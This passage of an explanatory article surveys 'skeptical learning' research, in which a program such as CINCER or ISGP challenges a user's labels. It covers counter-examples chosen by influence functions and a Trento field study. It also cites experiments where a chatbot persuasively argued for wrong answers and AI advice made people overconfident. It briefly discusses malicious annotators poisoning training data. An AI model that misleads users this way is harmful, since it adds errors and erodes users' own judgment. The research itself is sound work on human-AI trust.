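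It then searches the training data for the example that most supports its prediction, a "counter-example" in the paper's terms, and shows it to her with the new one. She can relabel either or both. Here she would keep "gym" for today and change an old visit from "university" to "gym". If today's label had been wrong instead, a correctly labelled old example would have shown her why the program flagged it.

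### How CINCER chooses the old example

The ideal counter-example is the one whose removal would most increase the probability of the user's label. To find it directly, the program would have to remove each stored example in turn and retrain the model, so 1,000 examples would require 1,000 rounds of training for each challenge. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of each removal without retraining.

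A neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives an example's label a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how fast the loss on example z rises as each parameter increases. If two examples have opposite gradients, any small adjustment that fits one of them better fits the other worse. CINCER picks the old example z_k that conflicts most with the new example z̃, by maximizing

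−∇ℓ(z̃)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_k).

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the new example's gradient is (1, −2). Ignoring F for now, an old example with gradient (−1, 1) scores −(−1 − 2) = 3. An old example with gradient (0.5, 0) scores −0.5, which means it slightly supports the user's label. CINCER would show her the example that scored 3.

The matrix F accounts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. The standard formula uses the Hessian instead, which describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. That formula assumes training has reached a low point of the loss, which rarely happens when training stops early, and wrong labels distort the curvature further. Teso and colleagues found the rankings unstable, so they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the parameters change slightly.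 The Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian when the model fits the data well and never produces the negative curvature that made the rankings unstable. To save time, they compute it only for the network's last layer.

Passerini and his co-authors also prove that, for models trained with the usual loss function, the old example that best explains a challenge is also the most influential one, so correcting it if it is wrong should help the model a lot. CINCER searches only old examples that carry the predicted label, so that the user can read them as evidence for the prediction. An influential example can still be an unusual case that looks nothing like the new one, and they suggest filtering for similarity if this confuses people.

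### How many wrong labels did it find?

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on personal income records, breast cancer data, newsgroup posts, and images of handwritten digits and clothing. They corrupted 20% of the training labels at random, including in the starting set of 100 examples (500 for the newsgroup posts). CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more labels, and had higher F1 scores, than skeptical learning without counter-examples or a version that deleted suspect old examples instead of relabelling them. In general it found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods. About 5% of its queries involved no wrong label, compared with the 64% expected if it had picked two labels at random each time.

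A query also counts as useful if the user's new label was right and the old one was wrong, so the 5% is not the rate at which CINCER doubted correct answers. About a third of the labels CINCER cleaned were old ones.

Part of CINCER's advantage follows from the design. In a run with 100 starting examples and 100 new ones, each group has about 20 wrong labels, so a program that checks only new labels can correct at most half. CINCER also asks the user to check two labels per query. A fairer comparison is with a version that shows the user the old example most similar to the new one. On the income records, that version cleaned as many labels as CINCER but had a lower F1 score, which suggests that choosing influential examples helps.

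Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. The student at the gym made the same mistake several times, and correcting one visit leaves the others in place. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors will probably affect whole groups of counter-examples, and they propose future work on correcting several at once. Half an hour of raw sensor readings would also mean nothing to a phone user, so Bontempelli suggests displaying coordinates on a map. In his 2024 thesis, he notes that nobody had yet tested CINCER with real users.

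### When the user's world has changed

Labels can also go out of date, as when the user moves out of her flat or starts using another word for the same place. Bontempelli worked with Giunchiglia, Passerini and Teso to develop TRCKD, a method for asking the user about such changes. In his thesis, he gives the example of Ann, whose phone recognises the people she is with, including her boss, Dave. If Dave moves to another office, the phone should discard most of its examples of him. If Ann gets a promotion and Dave becomes her subordinate, it should keep those examples and file them under "subordinate". Ann knows which change happened, even when the two look much alike in the data.

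For each label, TRCKD compares recent examples with older ones. When they differ by more than a threshold, it shows the user its guess about which labels and relationships have changed, for her to confirm or edit. It then moves, copies or deletes the stored examples accordingly. In simulations it needed about 1.5 such exchanges per run. When several changes occurred in sequence, its F1 score was up to 10% higher than that of methods that did not consult the user.

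The simulated user always answered correctly. Even so, asking the user what had changed did not help when the program was slow to detect the change. The combined system that Bontempelli proposes also checks new labels for mistakes before it looks for drift, so a user who has just moved house may have to confirm several correct labels before the program asks what has changed.

### Real users answer back

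In October 2025, Bontempelli and colleagues posted the results of testing ISGP on people who could answer the challenges themselves. They invited University of Trento students by email to use the i-Log app for four weeks. Of the 77 who installed it, 58 sent sensor data and answers. The number sending sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last. Everyone who answered at least 75% of the questions earned €30, and three of the most active students won €100 each.

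| Week | What the app asked |
|---|---|
| 1 | Where the student was, every half hour; the program accepted every answer |
| 2 and 3 | The same question, plus the day's challenges at 7 pm |
| 4 | At 7 pm, which of the day's predicted locations were wrong |

In each challenge, the machine gave the student a time and her predicted location and asked whether the location was correct. If she tapped "no", she had to state where she had been. On most days, more than half the challenges went unanswered, mainly because the phone was offline or the student didn't reply within twelve hours.

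Students accepted the program's label in 25% of their answers, repeated their original label in 60%, and gave a third label in 15%.

Bontempelli and colleagues count the program as correctly skeptical only in the 25% of cases where students switched to its label. But students who chose a third label also abandoned their first answer. If they were right to do so, the program was right to doubt the first label in 40% of cases, although it predicted the correct one in only 25%. Some of the third labels may be memory errors, since the students were recalling a half-hour from much earlier in the day. Others may reflect fine distinctions in the app's menu, such as between "main home" and "other people's home".

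The challenges did not improve the predictions. Over the third and fourth weeks, skeptical learning had the same F1 score as a version that never challenged anyone, and the paper concludes that "there was no advantage in being skeptical".

In the final week, the students rated 76% of the predicted locations as correct on average. Bontempelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the program could answer many questions on a person's behalf. The figure is probably too high, because students had to pick out the mistakes from a list of about 30 predictions, and any mistake they overlooked counted as correct. They also left more than half of these evening questions unanswered, and they spent most of their time at home, which is easy to predict. The rating measures how well the program predicts locations, and a version that never challenged the students' answers might have scored just as well.

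### Why the challenges made no difference

In his thesis, Bontempelli attributed the result to the participants being attentive and therefore answering correctly. The 2025 paper describes them only as consistent, which is safer because a student who repeats an answer may be repeating a mistake. The paper suggests that the students stayed consistent because the study was short and asked only about location, and it predicts that challenges will help more in longer studies with more questions. That is plausible, since tired people make more mistakes, but nobody has tested it.

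Bontempelli and colleagues also blame missing sensor data. Some students switched sensors off, and the app did not work properly with some versions of Android, which left large gaps in the Bluetooth readings. They add that students may have found the challenges frustrating and rejected them on principle. The original plan included a focus group on how it felt to be challenged by a machine, but the published results report no findings from one.

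Another possible explanation is that the program was less accurate than the students. Suppose the students' labels were right 90% of the time, the program's predictions were right 76% of the time, and their mistakes were independent. The student would be right and the program wrong in 21.6% of half-hours, the reverse would be true in 7.6%, and both would be wrong in 2.4%. If the program challenged every disagreement, its own label would be correct about a quarter of the time, which is what the study found. The 90% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a program less accurate than its user will mostly raise false alarms unless it can use its confidence scores to pick out the disagreements where the user is wrong. ISGP's rule is not very selective, as it challenges at least half of all disagreements.

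The test was also poorly suited to detecting an improvement. The F1 score used the student's own label as ground truth, so a program that had learned her mistakes scored higher for repeating them. In Zhang's thesis, challenges lowered the score on such a test. Bontempelli and colleagues note that GPS coordinates could supply a ground truth for the university and the main home, but they report no F1 score based on it. The two versions also learned from nearly identical data, because most challenges went unanswered and most replies confirmed the original label.

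The researchers also had to remove ISGP's labelling queries because the phones did not send their data in real time. Instead, the app asked questions every half hour for three weeks, so the study couldn't show whether ISGP reduces the number of questions. All 42 students who completed the background questionnaire came from the department of information engineering and computer science, and 90% were men. Such a group may be more willing than most people to overrule a program.

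### When a correct user gives in

Some of the students who accepted the program's label may have been right the first time, and the study can't distinguish them from those who corrected a real mistake. To do that, researchers would have to challenge some labels that GPS had already confirmed and count how often people gave in. The simulations can't show how often this happens, because the users in them never abandon a correct label.

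A program can easily challenge more correct labels than wrong ones. If 70 out of 100 challenged labels are correct, users can fix at most 30 mistakes. If they also change more than 30 of the correct labels (about 43%), the challenges add more errors than they remove.

Among recent experiments on how people respond when an AI system disagrees with them or proposes an answer, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design to skeptical learning. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%. People can therefore gain from a second opinion that is often wrong, at least when it is more accurate than they are. A phone user, however, usually knows better than the program where she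 is.

The same study is discouraging for CINCER, which relies on people examining its counter-examples. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. But all of these participants had already chosen the same answer as the AI, and people spent nearly twice as long on a suggestion that contradicted them.

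The wording of the question can also encourage people to accept the machine's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. People who had to enter the right value after rejecting a figure missed more errors than people who only had to mark it as wrong. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy changed little. The Trento app had the same imbalance, because only "no" led to another question. Beck and colleagues also found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, which supports Passerini's worry about automation bias.

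If people give in to a mistaken challenge, the usual scores can hide it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. When they worked alone, the majority's choices included 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When they saw its proposals, that share rose to between 81% and 87%. With the assisted labels as ground truth, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers were the same. Many of these excerpts had several defensible labels, as do many everyday situations. A skeptical learner could look better in the same way if it were scored against labels that its own challenges had influenced.

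People may not learn to distrust a bad adviser on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. When participants never learned the right answers, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time. With feedback after each question, this fell to 21%. A phone user gets no such feedback from the app. But the reasoning questions were hard (people got 47% right on average in a preliminary test), and the chatbot could argue for up to five minutes. A one-line suggestion was much less persuasive.

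The risk is probably greatest when the user no longer remembers where she was. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions they could skip. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. People were correct about a third as often as without it, but their confidence nearly doubled. The Trento app had no "I don't know" option, and it sent its challenges in the evening, when memories of the morning had faded. A student who wasn't sure could easily have mistaken the suggested location for a memory.

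### Annoyed users and dishonest ones

Teso and colleagues acknowledge that CINCER could annoy people with too many questions, but they reply that it asks only when the model is confident, and that each corrected counter-example should prevent some pointless questions later. The threshold for challenging a label can also depend on the user's patience, so someone paid to check labels would get more challenges than someone who only wants a working phone. In his thesis, Bontempelli adds that a program could learn when its owner is willing to answer, perhaps before bed but never while driving. The field study already limited its challenges to one time of day, and most still went unanswered.

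A method that lets people rewrite old training data also gives a malicious annotator precise control over what the model learns. Teso and colleagues reply that the owner of a personal assistant benefits from good predictions and so has no reason to sabotage it. Bontempelli would also restrict access to the authorised user. These answers are reasonable for a private assistant but weaker when someone else wants the data. The Trento students, for example, labelled data for a research project that paid them by the number of questions they answered, whether or not the answers were true.
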